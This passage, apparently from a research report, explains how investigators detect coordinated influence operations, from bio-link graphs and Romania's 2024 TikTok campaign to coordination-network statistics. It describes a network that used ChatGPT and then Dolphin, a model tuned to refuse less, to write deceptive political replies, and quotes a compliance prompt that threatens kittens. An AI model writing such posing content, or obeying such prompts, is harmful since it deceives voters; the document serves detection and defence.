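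OpenAI could connect the posts with the articles because its records showed that the same group of ChatGPT users had produced both. Outsiders could not see those records. In 2022, though, anyone who read the bios could have connected several accounts with EvenPolitics. A bio link makes a persona more believable but also ties it to every other account that names the same outlet. It is not known whether the operators had learned this or had not got round to promoting the sites.

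The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, placed all five sites in a network of 19 aimed at readers on several continents. FDD (2024) based this on shared servers, patterns in the email addresses used to create the sites, and links to social media pages that did not exist. Few real newspapers link to accounts that never existed, though they may have dead links to accounts they have closed.

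The operation continued after it was exposed. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), released that October, reported that each outlet was still publishing about eight articles a week. The following June, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reported that the company had banned more ChatGPT accounts. Their users wrote instructions in Persian and generated batches of comments for X accounts that posed as residents of the countries they targeted.

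### Comra

An outlet can also exist mainly as a set of social media accounts. Comra, which called itself an independent, "anti-imperialist" news outlet, attracted more than 150,000 followers in about a year. Its profile did not place it in any one country. People could watch its videos, including footage from Gaza and reports from Cuba and Lebanon, without leaving the app. It also posted in favour of African military governments friendly to Moscow and Beijing.

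The journalist Charles Davis investigated the people behind Comra for the news site The Redoubt. In *The new face of foreign influence?*, Davis (2026) reports connections, including through staff, to Russia, Iran and a pan-Africanist group that had received money from Wagner, a Russian paramilitary organisation. The Redoubt shared its findings with the platforms, and in April 2026 Meta and Google suspended Comra from Instagram and YouTube. TikTok first blocked the account in the European Union and later removed it altogether.

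Comra called this censorship but refused to say who ran or paid for it, and then stopped publishing. That refusal fits a covert operation, but journalists who once worked for state media may no longer take orders from a state. TikTok said only that Comra's content broke EU rules, and would not say which ones. So the case for calling Comra an influence operation is weaker than it is for Peace Data or EvenPolitics, where investigators found fake personas.

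A profile link mainly helps an outlet of this kind move followers between its own accounts. African Stream, a similar brand that the US government accused the Russian broadcaster RT of secretly running, had a page on Linktree, which lists a user's links in one place. Researchers at Stanford used the page to find accounts on eight platforms. Some were already down, including an Instagram account with 839,000 followers. The Telegram channel had 4,029 subscribers, so a list of alternative accounts does little to replace the audience on a large platform.

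### Building a graph of accounts and domains

An investigator can search for such connections with a graph that joins each account to every domain in its profile. The investigator might start with every account that posted about a candidate in the last month. A program first replaces shortened links with the addresses they lead to and collects the links listed on pages such as Linktree.

The program then joins accounts that share a domain, giving more weight to rare domains. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 12 list one obscure news site and 50,000 list a popular shop. The shop would create about 1.25 billion pairs of accounts (50,000 × 49,999 / 2), almost all meaningless. The news site would create 66, which a person could check by hand.

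Coincidence is also much less likely with the rare domain. Say that an investigator has picked out 40 accounts because they posted the same odd sentence, and finds that two of them share a domain. If the 40 were a random sample of the platform, the chance that at least two would list the shop is about 1 in 60. For the news site it is about 1 in 900 million. A common way to score this is

weight = log₁₀(N / n)

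where N is the number of accounts on the platform and n the number that list the domain. The shop scores 2.3 and the news site 5.9. Each extra point means that a randomly chosen account is ten times less likely to list the domain.

If coincidence is unlikely, the 12 accounts probably have something in common, but that might be a legitimate employer. The next step is to check when the accounts were created, whether their portraits are AI-generated or reused, what they post and when, and whether the site also names the accounts, as Peace Data's did.

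Operators can defeat a simple version of the graph by giving each account a different site. Accounts that listed Nio Thinker and accounts that listed Savannah Time would look unrelated, and their different politics would make them seem even less connected. Investigators can counter this by first grouping the sites, using shared servers and other technical traces, and then treating each group as a single domain. Once FDD had connected the 19 sites, an account that listed any of them became a lead to the rest.

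Investigators can sometimes trace the links to a person. FDD (2025) connected the site Iran Hayom with a second site, and found the second site's creator through a CV posted on Telegram in 2017. The CV showed he had worked for a Spanish-language channel run by Iran's state broadcaster. FDD judged that he was likely involved in Iran Hayom but had not determined whether he acted alone or with others, including the Iranian government.

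### Innocent explanations

A small local newspaper could fail every check so far. Its 12 reporters all link to its site, and the site lists them. They may have opened their accounts in the same week because the editor told them to, and had their portraits taken against the same wall. They also post from Monday to Friday. Unlike fake personas, though, they can be reached by telephone and have former colleagues and earlier work. Freelancers are harder to classify. Peace Data's writers were real people with real profiles, and a graph would have put them beside the personas who had deceived them.

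Fans and volunteers link their profiles to the sites of bands, churches and candidates. Affiliate sellers, who earn a commission on each sale, link to the shop they promote, and some run dozens of accounts with stolen photographs. On a graph, these accounts can look like an influence operation, but reading their posts shows the difference.

Matching accounts by domain can wrongly connect those that use a link-in-bio service such as Linktree, because millions of people may share the service's domain. Two accounts that list the same Linktree page, however, probably have one owner. DiResta and colleagues used such a page to follow 10Votes, a supposed progressive group whose Twitter account showed signs of being run from Iran. The page listed Twitter, YouTube and Instagram accounts that were gone, and TikTok and Reddit accounts that were still active.

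Few studies measure bio links on their own, so there is no reliable error rate for them, as there is for AI-generated faces. The known cases also make the method look more effective than anyone has shown it to be. Investigators found Peace Data through the FBI, the 2024 Storm-2035 accounts through ChatGPT records and Comra through a journalist's inquiries, and nobody has shown that a scan of profiles would have found any of them first.

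The EvenPolitics data provide the best figures and suggest that a scan of profiles would miss most accounts. At most five of the 37 presented themselves as part of the outlet: the three contributors, the official account and its back-up. Twenty shared its content, and the other 17 did neither. To find those 17, an investigator would have had to compare what the accounts posted and when.

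## Repeated messages and hashtag campaigns

An account can help an influence operation without linking to any outlet if it repeats a message, or boosts someone else's, alongside enough other accounts.

Operators aim much of this repetition at the software that selects which topics and posts people see. Trending lists typically rank topics by how sharply their number of posts is rising. Recommendation systems select posts that a person is likely to watch or answer, based partly on how others have reacted. Neither can easily distinguish a thousand interested people from a thousand accounts controlled by one person. Repetition can also influence readers directly, since a voter who sees the same opinion from forty strangers may conclude that most people hold it. An account with no followers can reach an audience by replying to a senator or commenting under a popular video.

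The simplest form of repeated messaging is copied text, where many accounts post the same words. Anyone can find these posts with a search. In a hashtag campaign, like the one in the Tibetan exile election, many accounts post the same hashtags to make a topic look popular, though the surrounding text can differ. Sharing one popular hashtag isn't a sign that accounts are connected, but sharing the same three, one of them newly coined, is a better clue.

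In a timed burst, a group of accounts post within the same seconds or become active in the same week. Real viewers also do this during a televised debate. Boosting means adding likes, views or reposts to other people's posts, or followers to their accounts, often for money. Boosting accounts may never write anything, so investigators have no text to compare, and the person they boost may not know about it.

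### Romania, 2024

All of these forms appeared in Romania in November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist and pro-Russian independent, declared no campaign budget and polled below 1% four weeks before the presidential election. He won the first round on 24 November with more than two million votes, almost 23% of the total. He campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which has nearly nine million users in a country of 19 million. VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) reconstructs the online campaign, mostly from declassified Romanian documents, TikTok's own disclosures and press investigations.

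Some of the repetition came from volunteers. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes Propagator, a Telegram channel that opened on 15 June 2024 and grew to almost 8,000 subscribers. It supplied more than 1,800 photos and videos and directed members to 41 county groups, which Georgescu's Linktree page also listed. Moderators repeatedly told members to add their own titles, music and effects before posting, because platforms limit the reach of copies. This produced many near-duplicates that software could classify as original. Moderators also gave instructions for commenting on popular videos, including those of rival candidates, and suggested hashtags and emoji. Supporters who do this under their own names are campaigning, and DFRLab notes that such coordination is not inherently illegal.

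According to Romanian intelligence, nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu TikTok accounts became very active about two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had done very little until 11 November. Each connected from its own internet address, so TikTok could not link them by address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* reports that bots posted identical hashtags and strings of emoji.

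TikTok disclosed a network of about 27,200 fake accounts that mostly posted comments and operated through a seller of fake engagement, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok said the network promoted AUR, a nationalist party, and "to a lesser extent" Georgescu. It is unclear how much this network overlapped with the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence documents.

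More than a hundred influencers, with about eight million active followers in total, took a paid job through FameUp, a Romanian marketplace that matches advertisers with influencers. Two organisations that VIGINUM could not find online placed the order. The influencers were to urge people to vote, describe the ideal president without naming anyone, and add three hashtags: #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"), #prezidentiale2024 and #unliderpotrivitpentrumine ("a leader who suits me"). Alliance4Europe's *Georgescu's Unexpected Win* describes influencers reading a copied script about neutrality in the war in Ukraine, a major point of Georgescu's campaign. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments on the videos with Georgescu's name, as if viewers had recognised him in the description.

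The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* reports that most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting. It counts about 130 accounts that used the hashtags, only 51 of which still had the posts up when the ministry wrote. The pay was about 390 lei (€78) per 20,000 followers. At that rate, one video from every influencer would have cost roughly €31,000.

Hashtag views are a poor measure of the campaign's effect before the vote. DFRLab counted 1.4 billion views for Georgescu's twelve main hashtags in a figure published on 12 December. The ministry dates the sudden surge, which reached hundreds of millions of views, to after 25 November, when millions of people wanted to know about the winner. The total probably also counts videos with several of the hashtags more than once.

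Fake engagement can make a politician more visible on TikTok, as the Romanian outlet Recorder showed in an experiment that DFRLab describes. An entrepreneur invented a politician, used code to push a video to a million views in an hour, and added fake comments and likes. TikTok then began suggesting the invented politician in its search bar. TikTok had also suggested Georgescu's name to people looking at the account of his rival Elena Lasconi.

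It is still uncertain who ordered the campaign. Romanian officials suggested that a foreign state was involved, and the ministry compared the influencer scheme to a Russian one in Ukraine that also used scripts, set hashtags and unwitting influencers. But different groups can use similar methods, and in December 2024 DFRLab wrote that nobody had found ties between Georgescu and Russian-affiliated groups. The known payments suggest more than one possible source. One Romanian TikTok user gave at least $381,000 through the app's donation system to influencers who backed Georgescu. A supposedly South African agency offered €1,000 a video. Le Monde traced the agency to the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos, and VIGINUM found technical links between that company and a Ukrainian advertising agency.

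On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election, finding "multiple irregularities and violations of electoral legislation" (Fortune, 2024). The same month, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its recommendation system and its rules on political advertising. The proceedings were still open in February 2026 (Reuters, *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says*, 2026). Before the repeat election in May 2025, monitors found another 323 TikTok accounts impersonating candidates or parties (Democracy Reporting International, *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*).

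### A network of AI replies in the 2024 US campaign

In Romania in 2024, people had to edit the same clips by hand to make them look different. A network in the US campaign that year automated this step for text. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 X accounts that had made more than 130,000 posts between January and September, all of them replies to other users. A language model wrote each reply to fit the post it answered, so the replies had little in common except the side they took.

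The accounts posed as conservatives, with European-sounding names and pictures of Donald Trump, crosses, soldiers or cartoon characters. They also replied to posts about football, hockey and baseball, probably as camouflage. They supported Trump and attacked four Democratic candidates for the Senate. In two Republican primaries, they posted over 1,200 times for Frank LaRose in Ohio and over 2,800 times for Blake Masters in Arizona, both of whom lost.

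Leaked instructions show that the network used language models to write its posts. In May 2024, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June, the operators switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Dolphin often added notes confirming that it had followed its instructions, such as not repeating the original tweet or not mentioning Israel. Some notes mentioned saving kittens, which matched a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published. The prompt promises the model and its mother a $2,000 tip for obeying and states that a kitten will die each time it refuses.

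By mid-September the network had received only 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, about one reaction for every 23 posts. But a typical reply got several dozen views, because it appeared in a thread that other people were already reading. At 30 views each, 130,000 replies would add up to 3.9 million views, though from far fewer people. Linvill and Warren compare the replies to campaign yard signs, which passers-by see whether or not they stop. Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*, 2024).

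Linvill and Warren could not identify the operator. The choice of races, including a primary for a single House seat, does not look like the work of a foreign state, and the scale and skill seem beyond what one enthusiast could manage. They thought a domestic campaign was possible, if not likely.

Posting speed can reveal a bot network even when its wording varies. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes a US network that Clemson and Alethea first detected and that stayed active outside the election season. About 80% of its accounts were created in September and October 2024. It published a quarter of its posts at more than 200 words a minute, faster than anyone could write them.

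### From the Dutch election to the Hungarian one

In October 2025, journalists at the Dutch broadcaster RTL looked into who was reposting politicians before the parliamentary election on the 29th. Some of the accounts had odd names, such as Anock van Dinik. Dutch News' *Foreign "troll army" skewed election campaign towards far right* (2025) notes that "Anock" is unknown as a first name in the Netherlands. HEIO's *Dutch General Elections Oct '25* (2026), the final report of a group of organisations that monitored the campaign, says that Trollrensics, a research company in the group, then wrote software that listed everyone who had reposted a given post. The software found thousands of similar accounts, 550 of which were reposting political content.

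*Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026) reports that the 550 accounts had made over 23,000 posts since October, nearly all of them reposts of Dutch political material. They reposted the far-right party Forum for Democracy most, followed by Geert Wilders and his anti-immigration party, the PVV. The network also followed small, very active anonymous accounts in large numbers. RTL found 161 accounts whose followers were mostly fake.

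The accounts were largely in West Africa, although estimates of the share differ. Dutch News reported that RTL had traced more than half to African countries and others to the United States or Germany, possibly because those users were hiding their location. After X began to show where accounts are based, HEIO found that all the accounts that RTL and Trollrensics had identified were in Nigeria, Ghana or Ivory Coast. Security experts suspected Russia, which has paid for troll farms in the region before. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD said it had no evidence of a large state campaign aimed at the Netherlands, and HEIO could not connect the network to any state.

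Politicians may have no part in efforts to boost them online. During the same campaign, HEIO found about 23,000 Vietnamese accounts that liked the Facebook page of Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance GL-PvdA, over the course of a month. A supporter might buy such likes, but so might an opponent who wants the candidate to appear to be cheating.

Before Hungary's election in April 2026, Trollrensics noticed some of the same accounts following Hungarian profiles, including several of the dozens that used the name Laurine Hayven. The researchers identified the Hungarian accounts that 21 Nigerian accounts most often followed, then collected the followers of 21 of those Hungarian accounts. The Hungarian accounts supported Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, or Russia, and together had about 22,000 different followers. The researchers counted 1,770 followers in Africa and Asia, including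 1,040 in Nigeria.

Some of the followers were clearly mass-produced accounts. Of the 79 in Hong Kong, 20 had the same biography, written in English but ending with a Chinese full stop. One Hungarian account, huxit2026, had 6,461 followers, but the researchers could identify only 744 as Hungarian. Another 3,207 presented themselves as American Trump supporters, and the researchers suspect that these belonged to the Nigerian network too.

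The accounts had mainly reposted in the Netherlands, but in Hungary they mainly followed other accounts. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa think the aim was to make X's recommendation system treat the Hungarian accounts as popular and show them to more people. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether it happened. They also point out that 16.8% of the followers followed two or more of the 21 accounts. This proves little without a comparison group, because people with the same politics tend to follow the same accounts.

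The Nigerian followers are harder to explain as ordinary fans of Hungarian nationalists. However, many impersonated Elon Musk, his relatives or famous musicians, as scammers often do, so some may have been looking for victims rather than promoting anyone. EDMO reported that Orbán lost the election.

### What language models have changed

The Clemson network suggests that language models let operators paraphrase messages instead of copying them. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, tried to measure such a change by comparing X posts from the evenings of two presidential debates, 26 September 2016 and 10 September 2024. They used a language model to group posts with similar meanings, then measured how many words the posts in each group shared.

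| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts studied | 1,063 | 132,923 |
| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Reposts | 40% | 0.01% |
| Average word overlap within a group (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Posts that shared a timestamp with another, in samples of equal size | 91% | 8% |
| The same, within the most synchronised group | 13% | 63% |

Cho and Yoon read these figures as a shift from mass copying to varied messages on chosen themes, which would fit the use of generative AI. But the 2016 posts all came from accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, while the 2024 posts are a general collection about the election, most of it presumably from real people and news outlets. The comparison therefore cannot separate changes between 2016 and 2024 from differences between trolls and other users.

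The other contrasts have similar problems. People still reposted in 2024, so the near-total absence of reposts in that data probably comes from how researchers collected it. Identical wording in 2016 is mostly a result of reposting, which copies text. For the timing test, Cho and Yoon made the samples the same size by randomly keeping about one in every 125 of the 2024 posts, which would remove most cases of posts sharing a time. If 1,063 posts were spread evenly over the seven hours, only about 4% would share a second with another post. The 2016 times may also be accurate only to the minute, because the 1,063 posts have just 334 different times across 430 minutes.

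Cho and Yoon call the study exploratory and do not claim that AI caused the differences. A better test would compare the 2016 trolls with a known network from 2024, such as the one Clemson found.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* makes a fairer comparison because it looks for the same kind of account each year. Two Six is a contractor that offers this sort of analysis and gives its full method only on request. Its models identified X accounts that post pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material while hiding a connection or automating their posts. Between 5,000 and 11,000 were active for each country each year from 2024 to 2026.

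Between 2024 and 2026, these accounts halved their number of posts. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled on the pro-Russian side and doubled on the pro-Chinese side. The median number of languages a pro-Russian account used rose from two to six. Accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Two Six thinks the operators are probably using AI to translate and illustrate posts rather than to produce more of them.

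The change brought the accounts little attention. In all three years, the typical account got one reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions each year were about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 reactions a post, though some of those reactions came from the network itself.

Two Six's models correctly identified an account about 86% of the time, so roughly one in seven flagged accounts was a mistake. The company also excluded throwaway accounts and those that post only about another country's politics, which would have ruled out the Clemson network and many accounts built for a single election. Posting may therefore have halved because operators moved work to those types of account or to other platforms, not because they did less.

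Copying remained common in 2026, when only 10% of posts from Two Six's whole group contained original content, compared with 72% of the outliers' posts. Most of the accounts passed on what a few had written, much as the Dutch network did in 2025.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra found that fake accounts from 2024 and 2025 relied less on hashtags than those from 2018 to 2023, and more on comments under posts by journalists and influencers. It also judged that 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 were fake.

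### What bought engagement costs

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also ran the latest yearly test by NATO StratCom, a research centre in Riga that studies communication and propaganda. In these tests, researchers buy fake engagement and watch how platforms respond. Between September and November 2025, the team put 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. They received over 100,000 units of engagement from 30,011 fake accounts.

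The exact price is unclear because the report gives the cost as €252 in one place and almost the same total for a separate test with advertisements. The ten cryptocurrency payments in the experiment came to about $230. A few hundred euros bought activity from more accounts than TikTok found in its Romanian network. Ten euros bought 156,000 views on X, and a fake account on Instagram or X cost about one cent.

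The researchers checked the accounts after five weeks and the engagement over four.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But VKontakte, which deleted almost all of them, left most of their likes and views in place, so the posts still looked popular. Sellers delivered about three quarters of the orders within 72 hours, which is fast enough for the last week of a campaign.

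No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the researchers reported. TikTok removed the posts that the researchers showed it directly but left similar activity up.

The posts in the test were deliberately harmless, and a platform might act faster on a candidate's page during an election. The bought accounts otherwise promoted mostly cryptocurrency scams and advertising, but also some political material, including attacks on Joe Biden on X and criticism of Trump on Bluesky. One seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 between September 2023 and October 2025. Its income was very high in 2024 and fell sharply after that year's elections.

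## How coordination between accounts is measured

Researchers compare what thousands of accounts post, and when. They then build a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is unusually similar. They assume that people who don't know each other act more or less independently, so if two accounts have reposted the same forty obscure posts, something probably connects them. The connection could be an operator, a party's supporters' group or a shared hobby, and the graph doesn't show which.

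### Building the network

Researchers start by choosing a behaviour that unconnected accounts would be unlikely to share. Common choices are sharing the same images, links or posts, using the same hashtags in the same order, and posting at the same times. A program then represents each account as a list of how often it used each item. It drops accounts with very few posts, because two or three shared items could be a coincidence.

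As with the domains in bio links, rare items count for more, so the program weights each count:

weighted count = count × ln(N / n)

N is the number of accounts in the collection, n is the number that used the item, and ln is the natural logarithm. An item that every account used gets a weight of ln 1, which is 0.

The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weighted counts, the same measure that compares sentence embeddings:

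cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To compare two accounts, the program multiplies their numbers for each item and adds the results. For each account, it also squares the numbers, adds the squares and takes the square root. The score is the first total divided by the product of the two roots. It is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

If 10 of 1,000 accounts use tag 1 and 500 use tag 2, the weights are ln 100 (4.61) for tag 1 and ln 2 (0.69) for tag 2.

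| Account | Uses of tag 1 | Uses of tag 2 | Weighted tag 1 | Weighted tag 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 13.82 | 0.69 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 9.21 | 0.69 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.47 |

cos(A, B) = (13.82 × 9.21 + 0.69 × 0.69) / (13.83 × 9.24) ≈ 1.00

cos(A, C) = (0.69 × 3.47) / (13.83 × 3.47) ≈ 0.05

Without the weights, A and C would score 0.32, simply because both used a tag that half the accounts use.

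Even with the weights, two accounts that used only tag 2 would score exactly 1, although hundreds of others used it too. Requiring a minimum number of different items removes most such pairs.

A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, and most of their links are weak. Researchers usually keep only the strongest links, such as the top 0.5%, and then look for clusters. The simplest kind of cluster consists of an account and every other account connected to it by the remaining links, directly or through other accounts. Some researchers also set a time limit. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search that linked accounts only if they had reposted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

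### Early tests on Twitter

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general form of this method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* and apply it to five kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Data | Links kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the same username at different times | 1.9 million usernames | All | 7,879 connected accounts |
| Posting the same or similar images about the Hong Kong protests | 2,945 accounts | Strongest 1% | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
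| Using the same hashtags in the same order around the 2018 US midterms | Posts from October to December 2018 | All | 1,809 accounts |
| Reposting the same tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation | 11,669 accounts | Strongest 0.5% | One group for the organisation and one against |
| Posting about cryptocurrencies in the same half-hours | 887,239 accounts | Strongest 0.5% | Suspected price manipulation, spam and advertising |

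Some of the username clusters looked like deliberate deception. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the name @GullyMN49 within five days. Its earlier owner had been in the news for an offensive tweet about Barack Obama. Another six accounts swapped seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

Pacheco and colleagues chose hashtag sequences because they expected operators to start paraphrasing their posts with language models, and a reworded post aimed at the same audience would probably keep its hashtags. The largest group this test found on 22 October 2018 belonged to a coordinated gun-control campaign. Its 404 accounts all posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president about deaths from gun violence and called for stricter gun laws.

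Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) found a similar result on a larger scale in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*. They collected 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users in the month before the vote and studied the 1% of users who reposted most. These 10,782 accounts had produced 39% of the tweets, and the researchers linked those that reposted the same tweets.

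Seven communities emerged. Four were broad: Conservatives, Labour supporters, Scottish nationalists and people urging others to vote tactically against the Conservatives. The other three were small and the most tightly coordinated. One campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, one opposed a tax on disguised pay, and one accused Labour of antisemitism. Among the pension campaigners, the share of accounts Twitter had suspended fell as coordination rose, which suggests the most coordinated members were real activists.

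Nizzoli and colleagues also found almost no relation between coordination and a bot detector's scores. Pacheco and colleagues had earlier found that most of the linked accounts looked human in two of the three cases they could check. Bot detection is therefore a poor way to find coordination.

### Combining behaviours

Researchers could test these methods properly once they had lists of accounts known to belong to operations, such as those Twitter published for state-backed operations it had removed. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) compares 49 million tweets from operations that Twitter attributed to six countries or pairs of countries with tweets by ordinary users who had posted the same hashtags in the same periods.

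The researchers first tested single behaviours, using cut-offs chosen by hand in earlier research. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random account from an operation above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The usual cut-offs scored between 0.47 and 0.61, about the same as guessing or slightly better. The best possible cut-offs, which an investigator would not know in advance, scored between 0.52 and 0.72.

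Operations differ in how their accounts coordinate. The network based on shared links included 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones. The network based on very fast reposts included 71% of the Cuban accounts but 11% of those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Luceri and colleagues therefore built a combined network that joined two accounts if they were linked in any of five networks, based on shared reposts, fast reposts, shared links, shared hashtag sequences or similar text. The combined network included between 84% and 97% of each country's accounts.

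The researchers also began to pick out suspicious accounts by whether they had many well-connected neighbours, a property called eigenvector centrality, instead of by very strong links, because an operator's account may moderately resemble a hundred others without closely matching any of them. On average, this change raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation, by 0.42 while finding about as many of the operation's accounts. The combined network reached an AUC of 0.84. A classifier trained on labelled accounts reached 0.95, but an investigator facing a new operation may have no labelled accounts to train it on.

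Links can also connect accounts on different platforms. For *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) collected about 6 million election posts from X, 4.3 million from Telegram and 46,000 from Facebook, all from May and June 2024. Their program tested many combinations of cut-offs for link strength and centrality, and selected the combination at which even the loosest remaining cluster became densely connected. They flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 channels on Telegram and 25 pages or groups on Facebook, which made up between 0.4% and 1.5% of each platform's total.

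Most connections between platforms were between X and Telegram. The flagged Telegram channels often shared links to the Russian state broadcaster RT and its video agency Ruptly. They made up about 1% of the channels in the data but posted nearly half of the links to Russian state outlets. Cinus and colleagues consider this a sign of possible Russian interference. But many of these channels also promoted conspiracy theories about vaccines and 5G, and people with those interests may share RT without anyone asking them to, so the posts alone don't establish whether anyone directed the channels.

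### Legitimate coordination

The other clusters in the 2024 study show the difficulty even more clearly. The 19 X accounts that shared the same links mostly linked to Fox News. All 16 Facebook accounts with near-identical text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media company that was openly promoting its own material. The study's title describes such activity as inauthentic, but its method measures only similarity.

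Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether patterns of coordination could distinguish influence operations from legitimate groups. For difficult comparisons, they used members of the US Congress, British members of parliament, academic security researchers and a random set of users. They used 166 million tweets to build daily networks of six behaviours, such as posting the same hashtag within a minute, and trained a classifier on the size and shape of the networks.

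When the classifier was trained on earlier activity from the same operations, 98.5% of its alarms were correct. When it was tested on operations and communities that were not in its training data, it caught 88% of the operations' activity, but only 60% of its alarms were correct. These tests included one operation for every three legitimate communities. With one for every nine, only 28% of the alarms were correct, and operations would be far rarer on a real platform.

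Some of the false alarms had obvious causes. Members of Congress looked like an influence operation when they reacted to the State of the Union address in February 2019, as did British MPs on Remembrance Sunday.

Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect each cluster and its posts, and Vargas and colleagues intended their classifier to supply evidence to human analysts. Relying on human review works for a university team with a few dozen clusters, but less well for a platform that wants to suspend accounts automatically, where mistakes would silence activists.

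### Thresholds and comparison with chance

A rule such as "keep the strongest 0.5% of links" always leaves some links, even if nobody in the data is coordinating. A fixed similarity cut-off may leave almost none. When Nizzoli and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.9 to their British data, following an earlier study, only six links remained. Lower cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.5 enlarged the Conservative cluster much more than the Labour one. The choice of cut-off can therefore affect which party appears more coordinated. Nizzoli and colleagues avoided relying on one value by raising the cut-off step by step and recording how each community shrank.

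A chance model, which Pacheco and colleagues had named as future work, offers a more principled answer. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) builds one. In a table with one row for each time an account uses an item, shuffling the item column leaves every account as active and every item as popular as before, but breaks any connection between them. Any similarity that two accounts still show after shuffling is due to chance. Full shuffling takes too long, so the program approximates it by drawing items at random in proportion to their popularity.

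For each pair it makes B = 100,000 such draws and counts β, the number that produce a similarity at least as high as the real one. The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

A small p means chance would rarely produce so much similarity. In data on a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts that both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, p was below 0.01. For the more active pair, it was above 0.9, because chance would usually have produced an even higher score. In this model, two accounts with ten hashtag uses each typically score about 0.2, while two with 500 uses each score above 0.9. A single similarity cut-off would therefore flag accounts simply for being very active.

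Silva and colleagues combined the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, and tested eight versions of the method on nine of the operations Twitter had labelled. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75. It separated one Venezuelan operation from ordinary users almost perfectly but scored 0.34 on one from Iran, where the ordinary users looked more suspicious than the operation's accounts. The test also left out about half of the operations' roughly 9,800 accounts because they had too few reposts, hashtags or links to compare.

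The model corrects for activity and popularity, but not for shared interests or reactions to the same event, so supporters of one candidate would still look connected. A thousand accounts form almost half a million pairs, so about 5,000 pairs could have p-values below 0.01 even if nobody coordinated. Silva and colleagues therefore use the p-values to rank accounts, not as the probability that an account is innocent.

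Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary users can correct for some of what a shuffled table leaves out. An earlier study had concluded that thirteen states were helping one another's operations on Twitter, because their accounts interacted. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the analysis with a comparison group of ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Accounts from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, seemed to have a relationship with those from Qatar, but ordinary users in the same conversations interacted about as much. None of the 197 tests, which covered seven kinds of behaviour, gave statistically significant evidence of cooperation between states. The earlier evidence therefore no longer supports the claim, though this doesn't rule out cooperation, and the comparison users may not have matched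 the operations perfectly.

### What the labels are worth

Nearly all these scores depend on platforms' lists of removed accounts. Luceri and colleagues point out that Twitter did not explain exactly how it identified the accounts on its lists. If Twitter found some of them through shared links or reposts, a method that looks for shared links and reposts will do well at finding them again. Accounts that Twitter missed may count as ordinary users, so a method that correctly flags one is scored as making an error.

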